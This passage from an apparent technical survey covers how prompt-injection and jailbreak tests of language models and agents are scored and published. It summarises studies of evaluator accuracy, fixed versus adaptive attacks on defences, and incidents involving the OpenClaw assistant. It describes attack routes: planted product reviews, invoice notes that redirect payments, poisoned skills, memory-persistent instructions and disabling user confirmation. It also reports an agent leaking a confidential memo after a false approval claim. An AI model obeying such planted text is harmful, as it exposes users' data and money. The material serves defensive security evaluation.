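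Both methods did poorly on controversial topics. Erez and colleagues suggest that the test's definition of success may be too vague there, and that maintainers may need to rewrite or remove the test. A better evaluator wouldn't help much if people also couldn't agree on the right answer.

The study also reports that attack success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, depending on the evaluator. This is an upper limit rather than an observed shift. If Grok 4.1 and the verifier disagree on 33 of 100 responses, their success rates can differ by at most 33 points. But if Grok wrongly flags 20 of those responses and misses 13 successes, the rates differ by only seven points because most of the errors cancel out. Grok's accuracy of 59.5% on controversial topics would allow a larger difference.

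### How much the verifier adds

These accuracy figures depend on a verifier that can also be wrong. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with the verifier on 93% of them. If the verifier is wrong on 7% of all responses, the true accuracy of garak's detectors could be from 65% to 79%, and Grok's from 82% to 96%. Grok would still be better in the worst case, but its 89% may be too high if Grok and the verifier, both language models, tend to make the same mistakes.

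The total number of responses also probably includes many duplicates from the second and third scans, because the researchers set the models to answer as consistently as possible.

Even so, the advice on which detectors to replace is useful. A full scan cost about $15, and replacing all the detectors with Grok 4.1 added $5.25. Replacing only the few that would improve most raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% for 15 cents, and replacing the next group raised it to 88.6% for $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements, then fell slightly because the remaining fixed rules were better than the language model. A majority vote among three language models did no better than the best one alone.

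The retailer's team could copy this approach on a small scale by running a second evaluator on a sample from each category, reading the responses where the verdicts differ, and replacing only the detectors that are usually wrong. garak has had several releases since version 0.13.2, and its maintainers may already have fixed some of the faulty detectors.

### Eight evaluators and the same 1,040 responses

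Evaluators can also disagree because they define success differently. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on testing language models with attacks. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others used a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the evaluator.

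In the experiment, published in November 2026, the researchers gave eight evaluators from those papers the same 1,040 responses. The responses came from two fairly old models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The attack added a computer-generated string of characters to each of 520 harmful requests. One researcher labelled every response without seeing the evaluators' verdicts and counted 48 successful attacks, or 4.6%.

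All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the responses and accepted ten, but they disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successful attacks. An evaluator can therefore have a high overall agreement rate, mostly by rejecting obvious failures, and still be bad at recognising successes.

The table shows six of the eight evaluators. The rates combine the results for both models.

| Evaluator | Successes missed, out of 48 | False alarms, out of 992 | Attack success rate |
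|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword search for refusals | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, scoring harm from 1 to 5 | 16 | 16 | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, answering yes or no with stated criteria | 9 | 8 | 4.5% |

GPT-4o with the five-point scale produced the same success rate as the human labels, even though it missed a third of the successes, because its 16 false alarms offset its 16 misses. OpenAI Moderation missed nearly three-quarters of the successes and was still only one percentage point away from the human rate. A team checking an evaluator therefore has to compare individual verdicts, not just totals.

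The errors could also change which model looked safer. Based on the human labels, the attack success rate was 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that could easily be chance. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier, which made Llama 3 look safer, and 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI Moderation, which made it look more vulnerable. Only the difference with OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, but it came largely from 34 false alarms on Llama 3. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

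Some of these disagreements were about what counts as harm, which an attack success rate would not show. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests. In another case, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two evaluators flagged the story for violence, while two others treated it as a parody.

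The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When GPT-4o scored harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%. Counting only scores of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3% from the same scores.

Wan and colleagues also tried a much stronger attack that alters a model's internal processing to stop it refusing. Every evaluator rated this attack far more successful than the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Evaluators like these may be able to tell a very strong attack from a weak one, but differences of two or three points deserve little trust. The human labels are also limited, because they all came from one person and included only 48 successes.

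*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested evaluators on a harder set of 6,642 responses. An automated evaluator had already flagged every one as harmful, but human labellers judged only 1,437 (about 22%) to be harmful. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other evaluators did only slightly better than chance. They would do better on an ordinary test, since this set left out most of the easy refusals. However, teams calculate attack success rates by counting flagged responses.

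The evaluators sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. One attack tried up to 10,000 variations of each request, which let false alarms accumulate. On one model, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

### Evaluators that check what an agent did

In all of these experiments, evaluators judged a model's text, not an agent's actions. *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, used a language model to judge from records of the agent's actions whether attacks had succeeded. In a check of 100 runs, the model agreed with human reviewers on 96 and wrongly counted the other four as successful attacks.

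This was a small check, and the researchers were testing their own evaluator. Still, it suggests that evaluators do much better when they don't have to judge harm from wording alone.

### Four tools against ten applications

A scanner needs both effective attacks and an accurate evaluator. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) measured how well automated tools could attack, whereas most agent benchmarks measure how well an agent resists attacks.

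The researchers, at the National University of Singapore, used ten third-party open-source applications, including an online shop, an email manager and a banking assistant. They simulated some outside services, such as Gmail, but kept each application's own workflow and security boundaries. This matters because an attack that works on a bare model may fail in an application that checks permissions.

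They wrote 46 scenarios for these applications. Each sets a security policy, limits what the attacker can do, and gives the attacker a goal that would violate the policy. An oracle then checks the application's records to see whether the attack achieved that goal, regardless of what the tool reported.

One scenario resembles the retailer's leaflet problem. An attacker who sells products through the shop can post a review. A customer's shopping agent reads the reviews and summarises the customer's recent orders. The attack succeeds if the agent emails the customer's details to the attacker, which the oracle checks by searching outgoing mail for the real details.

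Zhou and colleagues tested PyRIT, Promptfoo, DeepTeam and Dreadnode's tool. Each tool tried each scenario three times, for 552 runs in all, and the researchers reset the application to the same state before every run. A tool that attacked through a conversation could send up to ten messages and adapt them to the agent's replies, but a tool that planted text for the agent to read got only one attempt per run.

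PyRIT, Promptfoo and Dreadnode each succeeded in 35 of 138 runs (25.4%), and DeepTeam succeeded in 29 (21.0%). These results are too close to justify choosing one tool over another. With partial credit for partial leaks, PyRIT averaged 10.50 points out of 46 and Dreadnode 10.42. But Dreadnode's total ranged from 8.50 to 12.50 across the three rounds, so the order of the two could easily change.

### Which scenarios the tools broke

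The application mattered far more than the tool:

| Application | The agent's job | Scenarios | Broken by at least one tool | Broken by all four |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inbox Zero | Managing email | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| ZerePy | Posting on social media and making cryptocurrency payments | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Clawith | Helping staff at a company | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Commonly | Helping a team in its chat groups | 6 | 4 | 4 |
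| Letta Code | Writing software | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Shopware | Buying and selling in an online shop | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpaca | Trading investments | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Banking Assistant | Answering account questions and paying bills | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Smart Home | Controlling household devices | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| kubectl-ai | Managing clusters of servers | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 46 | 18 | 12 |

Together, the tools broke 18 scenarios. All four tools broke 12 of these, two tools broke another two, and only one tool broke each of the remaining four. None of the tools broke any of the 14 scenarios for the banking, smart-home and server-management applications.

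Using several tools therefore broke only a few more scenarios than using PyRIT or Dreadnode alone. Those two each broke 15 and together broke 17. Promptfoo added one more, and DeepTeam added none. In each of the four scenarios that only one tool broke, that tool succeeded in just one run, which may reflect luck more than any special strength. A tool that succeeds in a third of its runs on average will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

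In one Clawith scenario, for example, an ordinary employee tries to get a confidential memo that a private agent holds for managers. Promptfoo failed in all three of its main runs but succeeded on the fifth message of another run, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a case study. The company's assistant refused at first, then accepted a false claim that a project lead had approved the request. It then asked the private agent for the memo's contents and posted them in the group chat. A team that had stopped after the three main runs would have wrongly concluded that Promptfoo couldn't break this scenario.

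In the product-review scenario, all four tools failed in every run. But in another Shopware scenario, all four got the shopping agent to buy something outside the category the customer had asked for in every run. Planted text could therefore influence the agent, at least when it was choosing a product. The results don't show whether the agent would have resisted every attempt to make it email private data, or whether the tools just didn't write a review that worked.

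### Estimating what the tools missed

Zhou and colleagues don't estimate how many more scenarios tools like these could break. The calculation below uses their counts but is not part of their work.

The animal-counting method for two testers has a relative for larger numbers of surveys, called Chao2. If many species turned up in only one survey, there are probably others that turned up in none. *STADS* (2018) applied the formula to software testing. The version in *Profiling of the TCRβ repertoire in non-model species using high-throughput sequencing*, a study of immune-cell receptors, adjusts for a small number of samples:

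estimated total = *S* + ((*m* − 1) / *m*) × *q*₁² / (2*q*₂)

Here *S* is the number of scenarios that at least one tool broke, and *m* is the number of tools. *q*₁ is the number that exactly one tool broke, and *q*₂ is the number that exactly two tools broke. With the GreyZone counts, the estimate is

18 + 3/4 × 4² / (2 × 2) = 21

This suggests that similar tools could break about three of the 28 scenarios that these four did not. But the estimate of 21 is probably too low. According to *STADS*, Chao2 gives a lower bound, and is accurate on average only if the items nobody found are about as easy to find as those found once. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, found that related methods tend to give low estimates when samples are small and some items are much rarer than others. The tools broke seven of the GreyZone scenarios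 in all 12 runs and four others in only one run each, so the scenarios vary a lot in how easy they are to break.

One lucky run can also change the estimate a lot. If Promptfoo's success in the case study counted, two tools would have broken the memo scenario instead of one, and the estimate would fall to 19. If one of the two scenarios broken by exactly two tools had been broken by only one, the estimate would rise to 27. A team therefore shouldn't plan its testing around this estimate.

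Even a precise estimate would provide little information about attacks that none of the four tools could carry out. All of them used GPT models to write attacks, worked through the same interfaces and had the same message limits. None could break a scenario that takes 20 messages to break, so such a scenario could never add to *q*₁ or *q*₂. The large overlap between the tools might mean that they found nearly everything or that they miss the same attacks.

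There is some evidence that other test collections share gaps. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, sorted attacks by target and technique into 24 possible combinations. Three widely used benchmarks, including AgentDojo, covered at most six of them. None tested attacks that disrupt a service or drive up its costs, although researchers had published one that increased a model's text processing 46-fold. Five combinations had no known attacks, but researchers had already described attacks for most of the others that the benchmarks missed.

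### What the unbroken scenarios show

The four tools broke 18 of 46 scenarios, but nobody has shown that the other 28 can be broken. The tools could therefore have found anywhere from 39% of the vulnerabilities to all of them. The benchmark would be more informative if skilled testers first tried to break each scenario by hand, which would give the tools a known number of vulnerabilities to find.

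The failures also do not show that those applications are secure. Each unbroken scenario was run only 12 times. Even if those runs were independent, the formula for clean results would allow an attack success rate of up to 22%.

A strict oracle can also record a near miss as a failed attack. In one banking scenario, the attacker puts a note on an invoice to redirect the payment. In one run, the assistant selected the attacker as the payee and asked the user to confirm. The run ended there without a payment, so the oracle correctly recorded no violation, but a customer in a hurry might have pressed confirm.

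The models were also fairly old and small. Eight of the applications used the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 mini, and the other two used Claude Haiku 4.5. The best models of late 2026 would probably resist more of these attacks. Newer models could also write better attacks, although Zhou and colleagues chose GPT models partly because some newer models may refuse to write them. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well the same tools would work against a current product.

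The small attack budgets are easier to fix. PyRIT's own model calls cost about half a cent to two cents per run. Running it 100 times on each of the 46 scenarios would cost roughly $23 to $87, plus the cost of running the applications. At an average of two minutes per run, this would take about six days on one machine, or less if the team ran several copies at once.

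## Experiments with fixed and adaptive attacks

A team learns little from extra runs if the attacks never change. Suppose the retailer's team tries 200 published hostile documents on its assistant, finds that 30% of them work, and installs a filter that cuts the rate to 1%. The filter may detect hostile instructions in general, or only those 200 documents and others with similar wording. The difference matters because a dishonest supplier whose first leaflet fails can rewrite it and upload the new version.

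Several groups of researchers have run fixed and adaptive attacks against the same systems. Their results show how far the 1% can be trusted.

### Twelve defences with good scores

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used several automated methods that revise an attack based on how earlier versions scored. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, and they didn't limit computing power. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

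Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change how the developer presents untrusted text to the model. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for testing agents, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, while an automated search for attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

Defences that train the model on examples of attacks did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%, and a jailbreak defence called Circuit Breakers failed every time. Of the four filters that screen text for attacks, three let through more than 90% of them, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

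MELON relies partly on secrecy. It runs the agent a second time with a different request, which the attacker isn't supposed to know about, and compares the agent's actions in the two runs. The search succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of how MELON worked and 76% of the time when the attacker had none, so secrecy helped a little but didn't prevent most attacks.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so faulty evaluators can't explain these rates. But the experiment tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A rate of 96% after a long search doesn't mean that 96% of ordinary attackers would succeed. The experiment also used different benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's rate of 71% doesn't show that it is the strongest of the 12.

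On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competition's participants together found a working attack for every scenario. This compares one program with a large group of people, and a single tester with only an afternoon might well do worse than the program.

### One model before and after

An earlier US government exercise found a similar gap. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model resisted the known attacks in AgentDojo much better than its predecessor. Testers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model.

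The strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The testers had developed the new attacks on one random set of tasks and measured them on another, so the 81% doesn't come from tailoring an attack to each task. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other simulated settings, which the testers hadn't used during development. An attacker might therefore be able to practise on a copy of the model without seeing the retailer's assistant.

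Repeating an attack can raise its success rate, as adapting it can. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times on five tasks, without changing the attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A report that compares one attempt at a fixed attack with many attempts at an adaptive one therefore doesn't separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of repetition.

### When the adaptive attack does worse

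Expert testers are expensive, and few companies could repeat either of these exercises after every update. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a cheaper test that doesn't need expert testers. A language model writes a new attack based on how often earlier ones succeeded, and the program tries it on the agent. After six rounds, the program reports the best attack. The program has no information about which defence the agent is using.

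The table gives the results for agents running GPT-4o mini, a fairly old model, on 389 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The last column shows how often the agents completed users' tasks when nobody attacked them.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Warns the model about untrusted text | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
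| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Limits the agent's actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
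| CaMeL | Limits the agent's actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | Limits the agent's actions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

The fixed attack results were still useful, because the ten defences ranked in a fairly similar order under both kinds of attack. The rank correlation worked out from these figures is 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Every defence that did badly against the fixed attack also did badly against the adaptive one. Good scores against the fixed attack were less reliable. PIGuard and CaMeL both stopped it completely, but against the adaptive attack PIGuard failed more than a quarter of the time, while CaMeL still didn't fail at all.

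This is probably because the filters classify text by how it looks, which an attacker can change, while CaMeL and ROPE check where the details of an action came from. That protection can make the agent less useful. With CaMeL, the agent completed only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks. ROPE preserved much more of the agent's usefulness, though some of the same researchers developed it. Nasr and colleagues tested no defences of this type, so their results don't show that every kind of defence fails.

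In several rows, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. With no defence, its success rate was about six points lower on GPT-4o mini and almost 16 points lower on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This could happen because the program, which starts from existing attacks, had to report a new one even if an old one worked better. Ma and colleagues set this rule to measure what newly written attacks add. The new attacks also tend to be subtler, which helps against a filter, but an agent with weak protection is more likely to obey a blunt command.

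A real attacker would use whichever attack worked best, so the higher of the two figures in each row is the better estimate of the danger, and even that is a minimum. A team that has both fixed and adaptive tests should run both, because an adaptive test alone could make a poorly protected assistant look safer than it is.

The user's request also affected the results. With PIGuard in place, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified exactly what to do, and 54.2% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to a document. Only 24 cases were of the second type, so the 54.2% figure is uncertain. Still, a test set made up mostly of precise requests would probably underestimate how often attacks would succeed against an assistant whose customers make open-ended requests such as "please sort this out".

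### How hard the attacker tries

PIGuard appears in three of these studies, with very different results. Nasr and colleagues got past it 71% of the time, using a search that had access to the filter's confidence scores. Ma and colleagues' program, which received only whether attacks worked, succeeded against PIGuard 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The fixed attack rarely worked on Haiku even without a filter (0.3%), so the low rate there is mostly due to the model.

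He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, ran six adaptive attacks against seven defences and an undefended model. For each, they recorded the success rates of the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for these fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against the defences that fixed attacks had rarely broken, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign.

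Part of the 20-point gap between fixed and adaptive attacks may come from the choice of cases. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on that many, so they used 40 cases in which the model was known to be vulnerable. Fixed attacks would presumably have done better on those 40 cases too. Running them there would have shown how much of the gap was due to adaptation.

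He and colleagues also trained their own defence, which kept the success rate of each of the six attacks below 10%. This is promising, but with about 40 cases per attack, the true rates could be noticeably higher. The result also comes from the defence's own designers, and the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked good in their developers' tests too.

An adaptive success rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the defence. It means little unless the testers also report the number of attempts, the model that wrote the attacks, and what the attacker could see. Giving the attacker more information or more attempts doesn't always help much. When Ma and colleagues gave their program PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it focused on getting past the filter and its attacks became worse at steering the agent.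 Doubling the number of rounds from six to 12 raised the rate only to 30.8%.

### A hundred million combinations

For FAR.AI's tests of July 2026, Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, and the other 44 modify the request or follow it up. The 1,000 random combinations and the experienced tester's 500 all came from these blocks, which allow more than 100 million combinations.

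All of these are fixed attacks. Some send a second message after the model replies, but that message is the same whatever the reply. The researchers left out attacks that keep adjusting to a live target because these cost too much to run across so many combinations. The expert didn't tailor the 500 to any one model either.

Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had none. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random combinations (1.8%) and 231 of the expert's (46%) were universal. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,000 for the two strongest models. These costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

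The tests are part of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known or easily found combination of these techniques should reliably get a model to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. This version covers only fixed attacks, so a model that meets it might still fail against an attacker who adapts. FAR.AI plans to tighten the standard over time.

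### Catalogues of mechanisms

The expert found far more jailbreaks than random search did, but both methods tended to work best on the same combinations of model and subject area. Timm and colleagues compared average success rates for the two vulnerable models in each of five subject areas. The ranking of these ten combinations was nearly the same for both methods, with a correlation of 0.93. The researchers concluded that the expert had exploited known weak points more effectively but hadn't discovered new ones.

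If that is right, a catalogue may not need an expert's best prompts to show where a model is weak. It could list mechanisms, meaning the general techniques behind attacks, and combine them in new ways for each test. An exact prompt stops being useful once a developer blocks it, but the mechanism can often be used again in different words. garak's newer probes already do part of this by applying one technique to whichever goals the user selects.

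The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Only one expert took part, and that expert worked with the same 67 building blocks as the random search, so neither would have found a weakness that none of those blocks exploits. The ten combinations come from only two models, and some of the agreement may reflect one model being weaker than the other.

Random search was also a poor guide to how serious the problem was. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, it worked 1.8% of the time, while a skilled person's combinations worked 46% of the time. A team that saw only the first figure might have decided the risk was tolerable. A catalogue of mechanisms seems a good way to decide where to look, but a team would still need a person or a good adaptive tool to judge how bad a weakness is.

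If each run of a catalogue uses new combinations, a change in the score may come from the combinations rather than the model. The maintainers could fix this by keeping one set of combinations for comparisons and drawing another for discovery.

### The gap on recent models

Most of the models in the prompt-injection studies were old or small by late 2026. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three more recent models from Anthropic with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that the answer was harmful.

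| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| A single persuasive rewrite of each request | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Adaptive search succeeded far more often than the fixed disguises, but the two success rates count different things. Franco tried six disguises on each request and counted every try separately, whereas one adaptive attempt could include many messages. On those counts, adaptive search was about 50 times as successful against Opus 4.8 and well over 100 times as successful against Fable 5. If each of the 80 successful disguises on Opus 4.8 broke a different request, they broke about 1% of the requests, compared with 8.5% for adaptive search, which is roughly an eightfold gap. The same calculation for Fable 5 gives at most 0.2%, compared with 5.0%, or a gap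 of about 23-fold.

The persuasive rewrites in the middle row were not adaptive, since they never responded to anything the target said, yet they did nearly as well as the full search against Fable 5.1. The search also tended to succeed early, with about half of its successes against Fable 5 coming at the first step. Much of the search's advantage may therefore come from writing fresh text for every request, which a catalogue could do without any feedback from the target.

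Franco used a newer model to attack Fable 5.1 than to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so the higher success rates against Fable 5.1 may partly reflect a better attacker. The low rates against Fable 5 could be due to its returning no answer to 44% of the attempts. Among answered requests, adaptive search succeeded about 10% of the time against both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

These results are compatible with FAR.AI's finding that Fable 5 had no universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak has to work on at least three-quarters of the requests in a subject area, while Franco counted any request on which at least one attack worked. Franco's requests also covered many more subjects, including insults and market manipulation. On cybersecurity, adaptive search succeeded against Fable 5 only 0.6% of the time.

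Some recent models also fail against a fixed attack. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (November 2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model helped with only 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, but with up to 99.4% when they used a single fixed attack. That attack was enough to show that the model's safeguards are weak, so it makes sense to run fixed tests first, since they take less work, and save adaptive ones for systems that pass.

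### How published tests age

A fixed test becomes less useful as developers learn to defend against it. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, models are becoming more robust to known static attacks, which makes benchmarking harder. AgentDojo's standard attack, for example, succeeded in only 0.3% of attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5. When nearly every attempt fails, the test can no longer distinguish good defences from useless ones.

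A falling attack success rate may mean that the model has become more secure, or that its developer trained it on the published attacks or similar ones. In the second case, the rate can be misleading. Training on known kinds of attack gave MetaSecAlign a rate of 2% on the fixed test but almost no protection against an adaptive one.

The supply of new attacks doesn't seem to be running out. In the competition that CAISI describes, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack agents running 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted 8,648 successes. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

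For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the end. Participants may have kept discovering new weaknesses, or many of the later successes may be earlier ones with a few words changed, since the organisers removed only exact duplicates. In either case, blocking the first thousand successful texts word for word would still have left thousands more.

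### What each way of publishing costs

Test builders have to decide how much of a test to release. If they publish everything, others can repeat the results, find mistakes in the scoring and run the test on their own systems. But attackers can also use it, and developers can train on it, either deliberately or because it ends up in data they collect from the web. If the builders publish only the scores, the test stays useful for longer, but readers have to trust the builders.

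The extended AgentDojo from the government exercise is now a public test that anyone can run through Inspect Evals. By contrast, Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition, keeps the test items for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they stay out of training data. The tracker had published 78 reports on individual models by late November 2026. It lists success rates of 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon for attacks seeking help with chemical weapons. Readers can't see the models' answers to check whether the evaluator judged them properly, and evaluators can easily disagree by a few percentage points.

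Most of the recent projects have chosen something in between:

| What the builders release | What outsiders can do | The main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole test (AgentDojo) | Repeat it and check the scoring | Developers can train on it, so good scores lose their meaning |
| A program that writes new attacks (AutoDojo) | Produce fresh tests for their own systems | Attackers can use it too, and results change with the model that writes the attacks |
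| The test setting and some weak attacks, with full runs on request (Dziemian and colleagues) | Try their own attacks, or ask for the full test | Outsiders depend on the organisers, and the public attacks say little about strong models |
| A redacted report, with the full version for approved readers (Timm and colleagues) | Check the details, if the builders approve them | Smaller companies may not get access |
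| Methods and scores only (Gray Swan) | Compare models | Nobody outside can check individual results |

The competition's organisers tried hardest to share their attacks without doing harm. They released the software for running the scenarios, plus 95 attacks that had worked on an open model from the Qwen family but on none of the closed models. Anyone can ask the organisers to run the full benchmark of 2,679 attacks. This protects the companies whose models are in use, but the 95 public attacks are almost useless for testing those models because they are known to fail on them. CAISI found that attacks that beat robust models often work on weaker ones as well, but not the other way round, so the attacks most useful to testers are also the most dangerous to release.

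Even the full benchmark isn't private from everyone. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating AI company the attacks that had worked on its models, so that it could improve its defences. This was surely right, but the companies may later do better on those attacks without being safer against new ones. A private test can also leak when a team runs it against a hosted model, because the provider receives every prompt, and only the provider's terms and good behaviour keep those prompts out of training.

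Regularly replacing the attacks is one way to keep a test relevant. Dziemian and colleagues hope to hold new competitions every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. But a model's score in March and its successor's in June would then come from different tests, making them harder to compare. The organisers could reuse a few old scenarios each time to link the results, though those scenarios would grow stale. The competitions would also need funding. The first had $40,000 in prizes, on top of staff and computing costs.

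Using both public and private tests would let readers compare a model's results on each. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with the company's own adversarial test. If a model did very well on the public evaluations and badly on the adversarial test, a reader might suspect that its developer had trained it on the public ones. The combined score would hide this difference, so the separate results matter more than the index.

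The retailer can make the same comparison on a small scale with the hostile leaflets it hides from its filter's maintainers. Someone on the team writes a new leaflet for each technique in a public catalogue, using different wording. Suppose the published leaflets now work 1% of the time and the new ones 20%. The team then knows, without running an adaptive search, that the filter has mostly learned the published wording. If both rates are about 1%, it is worth giving a skilled tester a few days to try to get past the filter. Once the maintainers have seen the new leaflets, the team should move them to its regression tests and write more.

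## Case reports and exploitation data from deployed systems

Tests show which attacks are possible, but a team with limited time also needs to know which ones attackers use. Researchers' case reports, a US government list of exploited vulnerabilities and figures from security companies provide some evidence. Most of the attacks they confirm used ordinary software bugs in AI tools, while garak and similar catalogues mainly test how models behave.

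### How ATLAS responded to OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that connects a language model to a user's messages, files and command line. It launched in November 2025, went viral in late January 2026 and had more than 145,000 GitHub stars (a kind of bookmark) by early February, according to Beardslee's *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* (2026).

On 9 February, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four incidents:

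| Date | What researchers found or demonstrated | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet | Stored passwords and keys, and full control of the container in which the agent ran |
| 26 January | A downloadable add-on, or "skill", could contain hidden instructions | The ability to run code on the user's computer |
| 1 February | One click on a link could change the agent's settings | The ability to run commands outside the agent's protected environment |
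| 3 February | A web page could plant instructions that stayed in the agent's later prompts | Lasting remote control of the agent |

Security researchers were behind all four, and MITRE doesn't describe any criminal attacks. In the second case, the researchers also exploited weaknesses in the download site to make their skill look trustworthy, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour.

MITRE's staff matched the behaviour in each incident to ATLAS techniques and drew the attack paths as a graph to see where the paths overlapped. The common techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, getting the agent to use its tools, and changing its configuration. In the one-click attack, for example, an attacker could turn off the step where the user confirms a command.

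Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the recurring techniques "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". Four demonstrations by researchers can't really support that claim, because researchers tend to publish new or striking attacks, while criminals might use the same open control panel every day.

MITRE also reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". Its table lists 14 techniques without marking the new ones, and some are clearly older, such as prompt injection and stealing data through an agent's tools, a technique ATLAS had added the previous September. The word "unique" is also doubtful, because MITRE says that all the techniques had already been demonstrated or used in real attacks elsewhere, so the seven were probably new only to ATLAS.

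MITRE still published its analysis quickly, 15 days after the first incident and six days after the last. But it had not finished investigating defences for three of the techniques, including one of the most common, changing the agent's configuration.

MITRE gives a CVE identifier for only one of the incidents, the one-click attack (CVE-2026-25253). A user who looked up their version of OpenClaw would therefore have learned about that flaw, but perhaps not about the open control panels or poisoned skills. ATLAS covers all four incidents but doesn't supply tests for them. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's partners have written code that imitates some attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots, and plan to release it publicly.

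### Langflow: from report to public test in 46 days

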